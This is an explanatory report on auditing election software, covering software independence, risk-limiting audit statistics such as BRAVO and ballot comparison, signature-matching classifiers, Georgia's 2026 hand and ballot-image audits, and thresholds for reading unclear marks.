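# Auditing AI in Election Administration: Software Independence Beyond the Vote Count

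## Software independence, paper ballots and classifiers

Election administration consists of deciding who may vote, giving them ballots, and counting the returned ballots. In the United States, local offices, mostly county ones, do most of this work, and they use software at nearly every step. A database holds the list of registered voters. In some counties, a program compares the signature on a mail ballot envelope with one on file. Scanners read the paper ballots and add up the votes. An error at any of these steps can exclude a valid vote or count an invalid one. Over the past twenty years, computer scientists and statisticians have worked out how to check the count without trusting the computer that produced it. Their method combines software independence, a property of voting equipment, with the risk-limiting audit, a procedure that officials carry out after the vote.

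### The voting machine without paper

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act (HAVA) in 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000, and many counties then bought direct-recording electronic machines, or DREs. A voter makes choices on a touch screen, and the machine stores those choices in its memory. The early DREs kept no paper record, so a bug or malicious code could change the result and leave no trace.

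Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack, then at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued that testing could not establish that voting software was free of errors. They made the argument in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), a draft for the committee then writing new federal standards. Finding every error in a large program is impossible or extremely expensive. Officials can confirm that a machine runs the certified version of its software, but that version may contain the error. They can also run parallel tests, setting some machines aside and casting known votes on them. Such a test may reveal a fault in the software, but not whether the fault changed the election, and the only remedy is to vote again. Rivest and Wack cite a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that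 held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. A parallel test would probably have missed the fault.

So they set a different standard, calling a system software-independent when an "undetected change or error in its software" cannot cause an "undetectable change or ...". The definition allows for faults that programmers and the testing laboratory miss, as long as a wrong winner would leave evidence that somebody could find afterwards.

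*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) offered a thought experiment as a test. If you could secretly replace all the software in a voting system with your own and then change who wins without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. The test also covers ordinary bugs, since a programmer's mistake can do anything a saboteur's code can. The program itself cannot be used as evidence, because programs are too hard to evaluate. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system."

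A paperless DRE is not software-independent, because the only record of the votes is the one written by the software being checked. Paper ballots that voters mark by hand and feed into an optical scanner are software-independent, because people can count them even if the scanner's software misreads every one.

A software-independent system is strongly so if officials can also correct a detected error in the outcome without rerunning the election. Whether a system qualifies can depend on state law. Suppose a county adds a printer to its DREs so that each voter sees a paper record before casting the vote. If state law accepts that paper as the official ballot, the system is strongly software-independent. If officials can use the paper only to detect errors, the system is weakly software-independent, and correcting an error in the outcome requires a new election.

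Another weakness of machine-printed paper is that it is good evidence only if voters read it. Rivest assumed that enough of them would. Later studies found that voters rarely check the printout and are unlikely to notice an altered vote. A blind voter may need software to read the printout back, and Rivest and Wack accepted that a system could be software-independent for most voters but not for such a voter.

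In 2008, Rivest also applied software independence to a machine that doesn't handle votes, the electronic poll book. Many polling places check voters in on one, a tablet or laptop that holds the list of voters. Rivest judged a poll book software-dependent if it makes no paper record as each person signs in, because officials must then trust its software for the number of people who voted, which they need to check the number of ballots. He held that a paper record made at the time would fix this.

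### Trust beyond the software

The 2006 wording leaves open what counts as the system, what counts as its software, and what it takes to detect an error. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) settles these points with a mathematical definition. Let P be the whole arrangement for running an election, including its people, hardware and procedures. Let S be the part of P that nobody should have to trust, and let A be the set of available audits. P is software-independent with respect to A if A contains a single audit such that, whatever altered version replaces S and whatever votes are cast, each run either gives a result that the correct software could have given or has some chance of failing the audit.

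Whether an election is software-independent depends heavily on A. An audit that the law forbids, or that a county cannot afford, does not belong in A. Two counties with identical machines can therefore differ in whether their elections are software-independent, and a new forensic method could make a system software-independent with no change to the equipment.

"Some chance" of detection is also a weak requirement. Jamroga and colleagues describe a hypothetical election in which officials publish a scan of every ballot. Auditors confirm that there are as many scans as ballots, add up the votes on the scans, and compare one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan. If the software has altered 2 percent of the scans, this audit has a 2 percent chance of detecting it, yet the system still satisfies the original definition. Rivest remarked in 2008 that detection should be sufficiently probable,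 and the formal version requires the probability to exceed a stated figure.

The original wording had a gap on the other side too. Read literally, it admits a system whose audit rejects every result, right or wrong, because such an audit never misses an error. Jamroga and colleagues close the gap with two numbers:

- ε (epsilon) is the largest chance, over all possible attacks, that the audit rejects a correct outcome.
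- δ (delta) is the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one.

An official who ignores the evidence and rejects the result with probability *p* has ε = *p* and δ = 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. A useful audit must bring the sum below 1. A full hand count of trustworthy paper brings both ε and δ to zero.

In one of their examples, voters mark paper ballots, a scanner counts them, and one trusted official counts the same ballots in private. The official announces the result if the two totals agree and raises an alarm if they do not. This system is software-independent because the official's count would reveal any error the software caused in the scanner's total, but the official could announce any result. Software independence assumes that everything except the software behaves as it should. Systems with end-to-end verifiability, which use cryptography to let voters and observers check the count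 themselves, do not make that assumption.

In the spirit of the original definition, S covers the software that records and interprets votes, applies the counting rule and reports the winner. It excludes programs that decide whether a person is eligible, such as registration systems and electronic poll books, which Jamroga and colleagues list among the surroundings that officials must trust. They add that S may stand for anything that might misbehave, and they plan to extend the idea to hardware, people and procedures. The mathematics allows an analyst to put a signature checker in S, but the analyst would then have to find an audit to put in A.

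### What the federal guidelines cover

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that HAVA created, publishes the standards that laboratories use to test American voting equipment. Its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines VVSG 2.0* (2021) made software independence mandatory for the first time. Requirement 9.1.1-A states that "the voting system must be software independent," and the accompanying discussion gives the DRE as an example of a machine that no longer conforms. Manufacturers may comply by using paper records that voters can verify or end-to-end cryptography, and they must document which method they use. VotingWorks' *Software Independence*, a short entry under this requirement, describes a system in which voters mark paper by hand, scanners produce a record of each ballot, and a later audit compares the outcome with the paper.

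Compliance with the standard is voluntary except in states whose laws require it, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). *Despite battles over voting, comity reigns at meeting of federal elections panel*, a 2026 report by the voting-law news site Democracy Docket, counted only two voting machines certified to the standard and five more in progress. Much of the equipment in use must therefore be certified under earlier versions, which allowed software-dependent machines.

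The guidelines' most important limit for other election software is their scope. They define a voting system by twelve functions, including defining ballots, recording and counting votes, reporting results and producing records for audits. The list does not include registering voters or deciding whether a returned envelope came from the right person. The EAC states that equipment for delivering and returning mail ballots is outside the scope. It does not mention signature software by name, but such software could not be part of a conforming voting system. Under requirement 10.1-A, which protects the secret ballot, a voting system must be unable to accept or store information that identifies a voter, and a signature checker needs that information to work.

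EAC's *Election Supporting Technology Evaluation Program (ESTEP)* (2025) lists voter registration systems, electronic poll books, electronic ballot delivery and election-night reporting as technologies that the guidelines do not cover, and describes a separate voluntary programme for them. That list does not include signature software either. The programme has made the most progress with poll books. The EAC had certified four of them by August 2026. For registration systems, EAC's *Election Technology* mentions only pilot testing.

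### Risk-limiting audits and the paper they rely on

A software-independent system makes it possible to find a wrong outcome, but someone still has to check for one. A risk-limiting audit is a check of randomly drawn paper ballots that has a known maximum chance of letting a wrong outcome stand. Officials set that maximum, the risk limit, before the audit begins, for example at 5 percent. "Outcome" here means who won, so errors in the totals matter only if they could change the winner. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure in which auditors keep drawing ballots until the sample gives strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the reported winner. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count should become the official result. Some scanners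 keep a cast vote record, an electronic record of how the scanner read one ballot. If officials can match each record to its ballot, auditors can compare the two and usually need far fewer ballots.

The audit never overturns a rightful winner, because an audit of a correct outcome ends at worst in a full count that confirms it. In Jamroga and colleagues' terms, ε is zero and δ is the risk limit. They make this conditional on officials having kept the ballots secure and on the decisions about who was eligible being trustworthy.

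The audit cannot check these conditions because it starts from the paper in the boxes. If someone removed a box, or if a thousand ballots came from people with no right to vote, the auditors would sample from the wrong set of ballots and confirm whoever won that set. Ottoboni and colleagues therefore call for a compliance audit, which checks that the paper trail is complete, was kept secure and contains only eligible ballots. For the physical part of this check, auditors can compare the seal on a ballot box with a photograph taken at the polling place, question everyone who had custody of a box with a broken seal, and compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures in the poll book.

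Rivest and Virza, in *Software Independence Revisited*, follow a scheme by Philip Stark and David Wagner in which a strongly software-independent system produces the paper trail, a compliance audit establishes that the trail is sound, and a risk-limiting audit tests the reported outcome against it. The scheme is weak on eligibility. Comparing signatures in the poll book with ballots will expose extra ballots, but not a ballot from someone who had moved away and was still on the roll, because that voter signed the book like everyone else. To catch that ballot, auditors would have to redo the eligibility decision, which software may have made.

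### Three decisions between registration and the count

Voter roll maintenance comes first, mostly before anyone has a ballot. Officials compare the list of registered voters with itself and with other records to find people who have died, moved, registered twice or never had the right to vote. The software typically applies a fixed matching rule, such as the same name and date of birth. It doesn't learn from data, so calling it AI would be misleading. When the software flags a match, local law determines whether officials send a letter, investigate or remove the voter.

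Signature matching happens after a mail ballot comes back and before anyone opens the envelope. The software compares an image of the signature on the envelope with one or more reference signatures from the voter's file. In San Bernardino County, California, envelopes whose signatures the automatic signature verification (ASV) software does not find similar enough go to trained staff, according to the county's page *Can ASV software recognize differences in signatures*. *SignatureXpert.AI*, a product page from Parascript, a leading vendor, describes the company's software as based on machine learning. The software's appeal is its speed, which Reuters' *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software in mail-in surge*, from September 2020, put at 1,000 signatures a minute, compared with two or three for a worker.

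Workers separate each ballot from its envelope so that nobody can learn how the person voted. After that, nobody can find and withdraw a ballot that the office accepted by mistake. Officials who discover errors before the separation can correct them one by one. Those who discover errors later may know how many ballots were wrongly accepted, but not which ones they were or whom they favoured. This makes it much harder to achieve strong software independence, which requires that errors can be corrected without a new election.

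Ballot adjudication means deciding what vote a ballot shows when the scanner cannot read it clearly, for example because the voter circled a candidate's name or filled half an oval. It happens last, when ballots no longer carry the voter's name. Scanners commonly apply a fixed rule about how dark a mark must be, and people review doubtful marks. Some systems also read handwriting and may use learned models to do so. Of the three uses, this one falls under both the original idea of software independence and the federal guidelines, because interpreting marks is part of counting votes.

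### Scores, thresholds and errors

All three kinds of software act as classifiers, meaning that they sort items into classes such as match or no match. A classifier usually computes a score for each item, such as a number for how alike two signatures are, and assigns the item to a class depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. A fixed matching rule works the same way, with a score that can only be yes or no.

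Reuters found that officials in each of 29 counties could set their own threshold, the minimum score for approving a signature. Two counties using the same software could therefore treat the same voter's envelope differently, even if the software worked as designed in both.

To call a decision right or wrong, one needs the ground truth, the fact against which to judge it. For an envelope, that is who signed it. Two classes and two possible truths give four results:

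| | The voter signed | Someone else signed |
|---|---|---|
| **Software accepts the signature** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Software stops the envelope** | False rejection | Correct stop |

A false acceptance lets through an item that the software should have stopped. Reuters reported one from Oregon, where the software accepted the word "deceased" as a match for a voter named Denise. A false rejection stops an item that should have gone through, such as a voter's own signature. The Center for Civic Design's *Voting by mail and the impact of signatures for voters with disabilities* explains that blind voters and people whose hands have lost dexterity with age are at higher risk of false rejection because they may be unable to sign the same way twice. In many places, a voter who is notified that the election office has questioned their signature can cure the ballot by confirming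 that the signature is their own.

Lowering the minimum score makes the software reject fewer genuine voters' signatures but accept more signatures by other people. Both errors can become less common with better images and more common with worse ones. VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters* reported in 2020 that the approval rate in Adams County, Colorado, rose sharply after the county printed a box around the signature space, while the rate in Larimer County fell as more reference signatures came from blurred motor vehicle records.

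The false acceptance rate is the share of the right-hand column that the software accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of the left-hand column that it stops. Neither rate gives the size of the columns, which depends on the base rate. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property sought, here the share of envelopes that the wrong person signed. When it is very low, most of the envelopes that the software stops can belong to honest voters even if the software seldom makes a mistake. Washington State's records can be used to quantify this effect.

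The table also applies to the other two uses. In roll maintenance, a false acceptance leaves an ineligible person on the list, and a false rejection flags an eligible one. In adjudication, the software may count a stray mark as a vote or miss a vote the voter meant to cast.

The two errors also differ in who might notice them. A voter who receives a letter about a questioned signature can object. A false acceptance may draw no complaint unless the real voter tries to vote and finds that a ballot has already been submitted under that name. In Rivest's thought experiment, applied to signature software, an attacker could replace the software with a program that accepts every envelope. Staff see only the envelopes that the software stops, so they would have none to review. To detect the change, someone would have to re-examine accepted envelopes. An election official in Douglas County, Colorado,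 told Reuters that in five elections the software there had "never failed an audit". If the auditors re-examined the same signatures, they learned whether they agreed with the software, but they could not tell from the signatures alone who had signed.

This difficulty rarely arises with a vote count. The voter marked the paper, the scanner's software cannot change it undetected, and two people who read it will nearly always agree. The law treats what the paper shows as the vote, so the paper is both the record and the ground truth. If a mark is unclear, readers may disagree about what it means, but they can still examine the paper. By contrast, a signature on an envelope records an act that no official saw. A flag on a registration may rest only on an entry in another database, while the truth depends on where a person lives or whether that person is a citizen. The question for each of these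 decisions is what can serve the same purpose as the paper ballot.

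## Georgia in 2026: a hand check of paper and a software check of images

Georgia held a primary election on 19 May 2026 and a runoff on 16 June for contests the primary had not settled. Officials checked each count in two ways. County workers counted randomly chosen batches of paper ballots by hand, in a risk-limiting audit. Enhanced Voting, a company working for the state, ran software over the scanned image of every ballot. Neither check produced a different winner in any contest. The image check used files that the scanners had produced, so only the hand count used records that the scanners' software could not alter.

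### Drawing the ballots

A risk-limiting audit begins with a ballot manifest, a list of the containers that hold the ballots and the number of ballots in each. The EAC's *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024), a guide for election officials, uses an imaginary contest with 268 ballots as an example. Ballot 57 is the 17th ballot in the second container of Precinct 1, because that container starts at ballot 41. Any random number from 1 to 268 therefore identifies one paper ballot, so nobody has to shuffle the ballots.

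The manifest cannot simply repeat the scanners' own figures. If a scanner reported 900 ballots for a box that held 1,000, auditors could never draw the last hundred. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, point out that manifest errors about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit. Officials usually prevent this by counting the ballots in every batch by hand, which in their model takes 95 to 99 percent of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose that officials instead weigh or measure the stacks to get a rough size for each batch independently of the scanners, then hand-count a random sample of batches to test the scanners' exact figures. For California, at a margin of 3 percent, they estimate that this would make an audit that compares individual ballots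 with their cast vote records about 438 times faster.

An accurate manifest may still list ballots that should not be there, so a compliance audit comes before the sample is drawn. *Auditing Elections*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, includes eligibility in that audit. It calls for checking signature verification on mail ballots, "especially if signature verification was automated", but gives no method.

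The draw must be unpredictable, or a cheat could leave the chosen ballots alone and tamper with the rest. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) reports that on 28 May, at a public event in the secretary of state's office, twenty people each rolled a ten-sided die to produce a 20-digit number. Software uses this number, called a seed, as the starting value for generating the list of random numbers. Nobody has to trust the software, because anyone with the seed, the manifest and the method can repeat the calculation.

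Georgia also published the manifests and the machine tallies for every batch in the state. On the day of the dice roll, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's chief election official, posted a hash of the tally file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026) explains that the public can use the hash to confirm that these are the tallies the audit started with. A match shows that officials did not adjust the tallies later to fit the hand count.

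People then read the chosen ballots by eye because, according to the EAC guide, a second machine often runs the same software with the same election files, so it could repeat the original error.

### When the auditors can stop

In a ballot-polling audit, people read randomly drawn ballots without using the scanners' interpretations of them. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) sets out the best-known rule for when to stop such an audit. Suppose the reported result is 55 percent to 45 percent and the risk limit is 5 percent. The auditors start at 1 and multiply by 1.10 (0.55 ÷ 0.50) for each ballot that shows a vote for the reported winner and by 0.90 (0.45 ÷ 0.50) for each vote for the loser. When the product reaches 20 (1 ÷ 0.05), they stop and confirm the outcome.

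The number measures how much likelier the sample is if the reported shares are right than if the contest was a tie. A ballot for the winner has a probability of 0.55 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so it multiplies the number by 1.10. If the first five ballots are for the winner, the winner, the loser, the winner and the loser, the number goes to 1.10, 1.21, 1.09, 1.20 and 1.08. After 100 ballots that split exactly 55 to 45, it is only 1.65.

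In *ALPHA* (2022), the Berkeley statistician Philip Stark explains why this rule respects the risk limit. In a tie, half the ballots would multiply the number by 1.10 and half by 0.90, so on average it would not change. The number behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets and never borrows. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even smaller. A wrong outcome therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the audit, no matter how many ballots the auditors draw or how often they check the number.

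The average length of the audit can be calculated from the logarithm of the running number, which starts at 0 and must reach ln 20, about 3.00. If the reported shares are right, each ballot adds on average 0.55 × ln 1.10 + 0.45 × ln 0.90, or about 0.0050. Dividing ln 20 by this average, using unrounded figures, gives 598 ballots. The last ballot usually carries the running number a little past 20, and allowing for that raises the average to about 608. The calculation does not use the number of ballots cast in the election.

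At 50.5 to 49.5, however, the same rule needs about 60,000 ballots on average, because a margin one tenth as large requires a sample about a hundred times as large. Most statewide contests are less close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008.

Another weakness of BRAVO is that it relies on the reported shares. If the right candidate won by less than the scanners reported, the running number may stall and the sample may become very large. Stark's ALPHA method instead estimates the winner's share from the ballots already drawn and updates the estimate as the audit goes on, while still maintaining the risk limit.

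### Escalation to a full hand count

If the number has not reached 20, the auditors draw more ballots, in practice in rounds. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) explains that officials prefer to draw many ballots at once, because every round involves coordinating county offices and unsealing boxes. A small sample may also show the loser ahead by chance, which would be awkward to explain to a suspicious public. If the evidence still falls short after a large sample, officials count every ballot by hand.

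Only the full hand count in a risk-limiting audit can overturn a result. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an audit that uses no sample. For a risk limit of 5 percent, officials could roll a 20-sided die and count every ballot by hand unless it showed a 1. A wrong outcome would then have a 95 percent chance of being corrected, which meets the definition of a risk-limiting audit. Sampling reduces the work when the reported outcome is right.

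A 5 percent risk limit means that if a reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of letting it stand. The EAC guide instead describes the limit as at most a 5 percent chance, once the audit has stopped, that a full recount would give a different outcome. That chance also depends on what share of reported outcomes are wrong to begin with, which nobody knows. If 100 of 10,000 reported outcomes were wrong, the audits would on average let at most 5 of them stand, alongside 9,900 correct ones, so at most about one confirmed outcome in 2,000 would be wrong.

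### Comparing ballots with their records

In a ballot comparison audit, auditors first check that the cast vote records add up to the reported totals. Then they draw ballots at random, read them and compare each one with its record.

If every ballot in the 55 to 45 contest has a vote for one of the two candidates, the reported lead is 10 votes per 100 ballots. If the reported winner did not win, the records must overstate the lead by at least that much. The worst error in a single record is a vote for the winner when the paper shows a vote for the loser. That overstates the lead by two votes, so at least 5 records in every 100 must be wrong. The chance that 59 random draws miss all of them is at most 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8 percent. About 60 ballots without an error are therefore enough, compared with 608 for ballot polling. At a margin of 1 percent, the comparison needs about 600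 ballots instead of 60,000.

If the auditors find an error, they weigh it and may have to draw more ballots. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, another set of Berkeley notes, includes one way to do this, the Kaplan–Markov test.

Finding the ballot that belongs to a record is difficult because polling-place scanners drop ballots into a bin and scramble the order to protect the secret ballot. Fuller and colleagues suggest that auditors instead draw a paper ballot at random, read the identification number that the scanner printed on it and look up the record with that number. A corrupted scanner could defeat this method by printing the same number on several ballots, which would leave some records with no ballot that auditors could draw. The method therefore includes a statistical test for repeated numbers. In Fuller and colleagues' simulation of a Connecticut contest with a 1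 percent margin, the method needed 55 percent fewer ballots than recent ballot-polling methods.

Many jurisdictions can compare paper ballots with machine results only in whole batches. In a batch comparison audit, people count all the ballots in a randomly chosen batch and compare the total with the machine's subtotal. One batch gives about as much evidence as one ballot in a ballot comparison audit, so larger batches require more counting. For Connecticut, at a 1 percent margin and a 5 percent risk limit, Fuller and colleagues estimate that batch comparison takes over 500,000 ballot readings. They estimate around 1,200 for ballot comparison, about twice the minimum for an audit that finds no errors.

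### What Georgia counted by hand

After the May primary, Georgia counties hand-counted 706 batches of ballots to audit the Republican contest for the US Senate and the Democratic contest for governor, with a risk limit of 5 percent. It was the first time the state had chosen two contests. The hand count agreed with the machines on over 99 percent of votes. After the June runoff, counties hand-counted 401 batches for the Republican Senate contest and the Democratic contest for lieutenant governor. Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports over 99.99 percent agreement for that audit.

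These percentages do not show whether an audit has met its risk limit. People make mistakes when they count by hand, and a few differences in a contest with a wide margin prove little. The stopping rule tests whether the differences could mean the reported winner is wrong.

The runoff contests had margins close to the one in the worked example. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2026), Mike Collins won the Republican Senate runoff with 55.5 percent of the votes, and Josh McLaurin won the Democratic runoff for lieutenant governor with 54.9 percent. Ballot comparison would have needed about 60 error-free ballots for each contest. Stark (2023) reports that workers tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 audit and estimates that his own method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300.

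The risk limit applies only to the contests that officials audit. The June runoff had 91 contests, and counties audited two of them by hand. They did not hand-audit the Democratic runoff for State Senate District 14, where only 145 votes separated the candidates.

In a 2026 special session, Georgia's legislature extended the requirement to several more federal and statewide contests and capped the risk limit at 6 percent in 2026 and 5 percent from 2028 (Verified Voting, *Georgia Audit Laws*). The number of audited contests rose from two to 20 for the November election (WSB-TV, *Georgia's secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms*, 2026). Workers examined 600 batches with 1,050,204 ballots, and their count matched the machine count on 99.98 percent of the votes they checked (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*,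 2026).

Verified Voting considers it unclear whether the result of an audit is legally binding in Georgia. In November 2020, the state carried out a full hand count of the presidential contest as a risk-limiting audit. The count confirmed the winner, but its totals did not replace the reported ones. If audit results are not binding, and the law offers no other way to correct a wrong winner, Georgia's system is only weakly software-independent.

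### What the software read

Georgians who vote in person make their choices on a touch screen, and a ballot-marking device prints a summary ballot. The ballot lists the choices in readable text and in a QR code that only a machine can read. The scanner counts the votes from the QR code. Voters who cast mail or provisional ballots usually fill in ovals by hand. For every ballot, the scanner saves a cast vote record and an image.

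In *Ballot Image Audit Report*, Wilson, Musick and colleagues (2026) describe how their company's program, Enhanced Audit, rereads these images. On a summary ballot, it ignores the QR code and uses optical character recognition to turn the pictured text into characters. It reads the name of the ballot style, looks up which contests that style contains, and matches the printed titles and choices to them. On a hand-marked ballot, it looks for filled ovals. It then compares its reading of each ballot with the cast vote record and its totals with the reported totals for each batch.

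The program is a classifier because it assigns each piece of text to one of several listed choices, sending doubtful cases to county officials. Character recognition commonly relies on learned models, but Wilson and colleagues do not name the engine they use. The matching steps around the engine follow fixed rules.

The state publicised the June figures most. The program processed 1,111,856 images from the runoff, and the comparison produced 23 discrepancies, all on hand-marked ballots. The May primary had a longer ballot and a more mixed result.

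| | Primary, 19 May | Runoff, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Contests in the hand audit | 2 | 2 |
| Batches counted by hand | 706 | 401 |
| Contests in the image audit | 1,785 | 91 |
| Images | 2,081,900 | 1,111,856 |
| Discrepancies on machine-marked ballots | 16 of 2,038,067 | 0 of 1,079,408 |
| Discrepancies on hand-marked ballots | 143 of 43,833 | 23 of 32,448 |
| Unreadable images | 102 | 0 |
| Images that needed human review | 23,655 | 1,149 |

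Wilson and colleagues count unreadable images separately, so the accuracy rates that they and the state publish exclude those images. They attribute the extra reviews in May partly to party questions whose titles differed only in the last character, such as "1" or "2".

The image audit found counting errors. In Candler County, election staff had removed a disqualified candidate from the files on one machine but not on another, which shifted the positions of the votes. On 12 ballots, the scanner recorded votes in the wrong place, so that a "Yes" in a local tax referendum became a "No". In Fulton County, a scanner attached the record of an earlier ballot to each of three later ones. A hand audit of two statewide contests could not have found the referendum error, but the image audit covered every contest and identified the affected ballots.

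### Why agreement between programs is not enough

In Rivest's thought experiment, an attacker replaces the scanner's software with a program that, when a ballot is marked for one candidate, saves an image showing a vote for the other and writes a matching cast vote record. Enhanced Audit would report no discrepancy, because the false image agrees with the false record. The audit compares two programs' readings of the same images, and one of those programs belongs to the system that made the images. It can expose reading errors, but by itself it is not software-independent.

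Wilson and colleagues, who all work for Enhanced Voting, acknowledge that their method assumes counties supply genuine data, and that current voting systems cannot guarantee this with cryptographic signatures. They consider audits that go back to the paper essential for software independence. One of them, Matt Bernhard, also co-wrote a 2019 paper on automated manipulation of ballot images. *Auditing Elections* is harsher and calls any audit that infers voters' intentions from electronic records "security theater".

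A mishap in Murray County shows that images can be wrong without an attack. Staff rescanned a ballot, and its new image overwrote the image of a different ballot. Enhanced Voting noticed because the county had exported its cast vote records a day earlier, before the rescan. If all the files had been exported after the rescan, they might well have agreed with one another, and only the paper would have shown that one ballot appeared twice and another was missing.

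Auditors could close the gap by comparing randomly chosen images with the paper ballots. That would make the image check a form of ballot comparison, so auditors would again have to find the ballot that belongs to each image. Georgia ran its two audits separately.

The state's case for the image audit rests on its coverage, since the software can check every contest before certification, which no county could do by hand in the time allowed. The software also tests whether the QR code, which voters cannot read, gives the same choices as the readable text. Wilson and colleagues have found no mismatch between the two in nearly 10 million summary ballots across four Georgia elections, and they recommend the image audit as an addition to hand audits. Raffensperger went further in the Georgia Secretary of State's *RLA, Ballot Image Audits of Special Election Confirm Election Outcome*, saying that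 both kinds of audit provide "independent confirmation". That is accurate for the hand count of paper. The image software is independent of the program that reads QR codes, but it depends on the scanner for its images.

### The dispute over ballots marked by machine

Raffensperger also used the results to argue against marking ballots by hand. In the Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026), he said that hand-marked ballots are the most likely to differ from what the voter intended. At the June rate, an election with 5 million hand-marked ballots would produce about 3,500 discrepancies. In the office's earlier *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026), the same calculation with the May figures gave almost 17,000.

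But the image audit could not show what voters intended on machine-marked ballots, which made up about 97 percent of the runoff ballots. It compared the printed text with the record that the scanner made from the QR code. If a device printed the wrong name in both the text and the QR code and the voter did not notice, the image audit would find no mismatch, and the county workers who read the same text in the hand audit would also find nothing wrong. Stark concludes that machine-marked ballots are not a trustworthy record of voter intent, which a risk-limiting audit needs. By his standard, Georgia's hand audits show that the scanners counted the printed text correctly, but not that the text matched what voters chose.

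Defenders of the devices reply that officials can check them. In *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019), Wallach argued that officials could test machines during voting and watch for an unusual number of voters rejecting their printouts, which would let voters keep the accessibility of a touch screen. In *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019), Stark and Xie calculated how much testing would be necessary and concluded that neither method could reliably detect a fault large enough to change an outcome. Voters can use a device in too many different ways for testers to try enough of them. The evidence that voters rarely check their printouts also supports Stark and Xie's position, since rejections rise only if voters notice the error.

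The figures for hand-marked ballots don't measure only voters' mistakes either. Of the 143 discrepancies in May, 69 arose because counties had exported images and cast vote records at different times, so the software compared one ballot's image with another's record. The vote totals were correct. Without those 69 discrepancies, the state's projection would fall by about half.

The remaining 74 concerned unusual marks or county reviewers' decisions about them. In Muscogee County, reviewers mistakenly credited 13 ballots to a candidate the voter had clearly not chosen, and the scanners missed faint marks on 8 more. Peach Pundit, a Georgia political blog, objected that such cases usually mean that two groups of people disagreed about an odd mark, not that a scanner miscounted.

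In June, 15 of the 23 discrepancies were of this type, and one came from the rescan in Murray County. The other seven came from McDuffie County, where the scanner recorded no vote in one contest although the voters had marked their choices clearly. A printing fault had already forced the county to remake most of its hand-marked ballots, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that the fault affected these seven too.

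## Connecticut and Clark County: deciding what an unclear mark means

In Georgia's May 2026 primary, the image audit and the original count disagreed about 74 hand-marked ballots with faint marks or disputed review decisions. Wilson and colleagues traced them to 38 of the state's 159 counties, 26 of which had only one. Unclear marks are rare, but they turn up regularly wherever people vote with a pen, so election offices need rules for reading them.

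### From a filled oval to a vote

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scanner that photographs the whole page finds and reads the ovals. The software corrects the image for uneven movement of the paper, lines it up with a reference ballot, adjusts the colours and cuts out a small picture of each oval. It then classifies each picture as blank or marked. Another type of scanner, familiar from school tests, measures how much light each oval reflects instead of taking a photograph. A filled oval reflects less light than a blank one.

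The usual way to classify an oval is to measure how much of it is dark and compare the result with two thresholds. Georgia State Election Board's *Definition of Vote* (2026) requires scanners to count a mark as a vote if it fills at least 20 percent of the area inside the oval and to ignore it if it fills less than 10 percent. A mark in between sends the ballot to a vote review panel, which counts the vote if the voter has indicated a choice "clearly and without question". The threshold rule is fixed and involves no learning from data.

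NIST, the federal standards institute, described a marginal mark as one that is neither clearly a vote nor clearly a non-vote, and compared it to the dimpled chads of punch-card ballots.

The percentages are policy choices. Georgia's scanners used their factory settings of 12 and 35 percent in the June 2020 primary, according to Georgia Public Broadcasting (2020). Lightly marked or mismarked ballots failed to register in at least five counties, and that September the Board adopted the 10 percent cut-off. Niesse (2020), a reporter for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, described the argument. Opponents wanted officials to count every vote whose intent was clear, while the majority wanted a defined standard that would not overwhelm review panels. The Brennan Center (2020), a law and policy institute, had urged the Board to use 5 and 25 percent and to let counties choose more sensitive settings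 if tests supported them. The same mark can fare differently under each pair of thresholds:

| Share of the oval filled | Factory settings (12 and 35) | Georgia's rule (10 and 20) | Brennan Center's proposal (5 and 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | No vote | No vote | Review |
| 11 percent | No vote | Review | Review |
| 22 percent | Review | Vote | Review |
| 40 percent | Vote | Vote | Vote |

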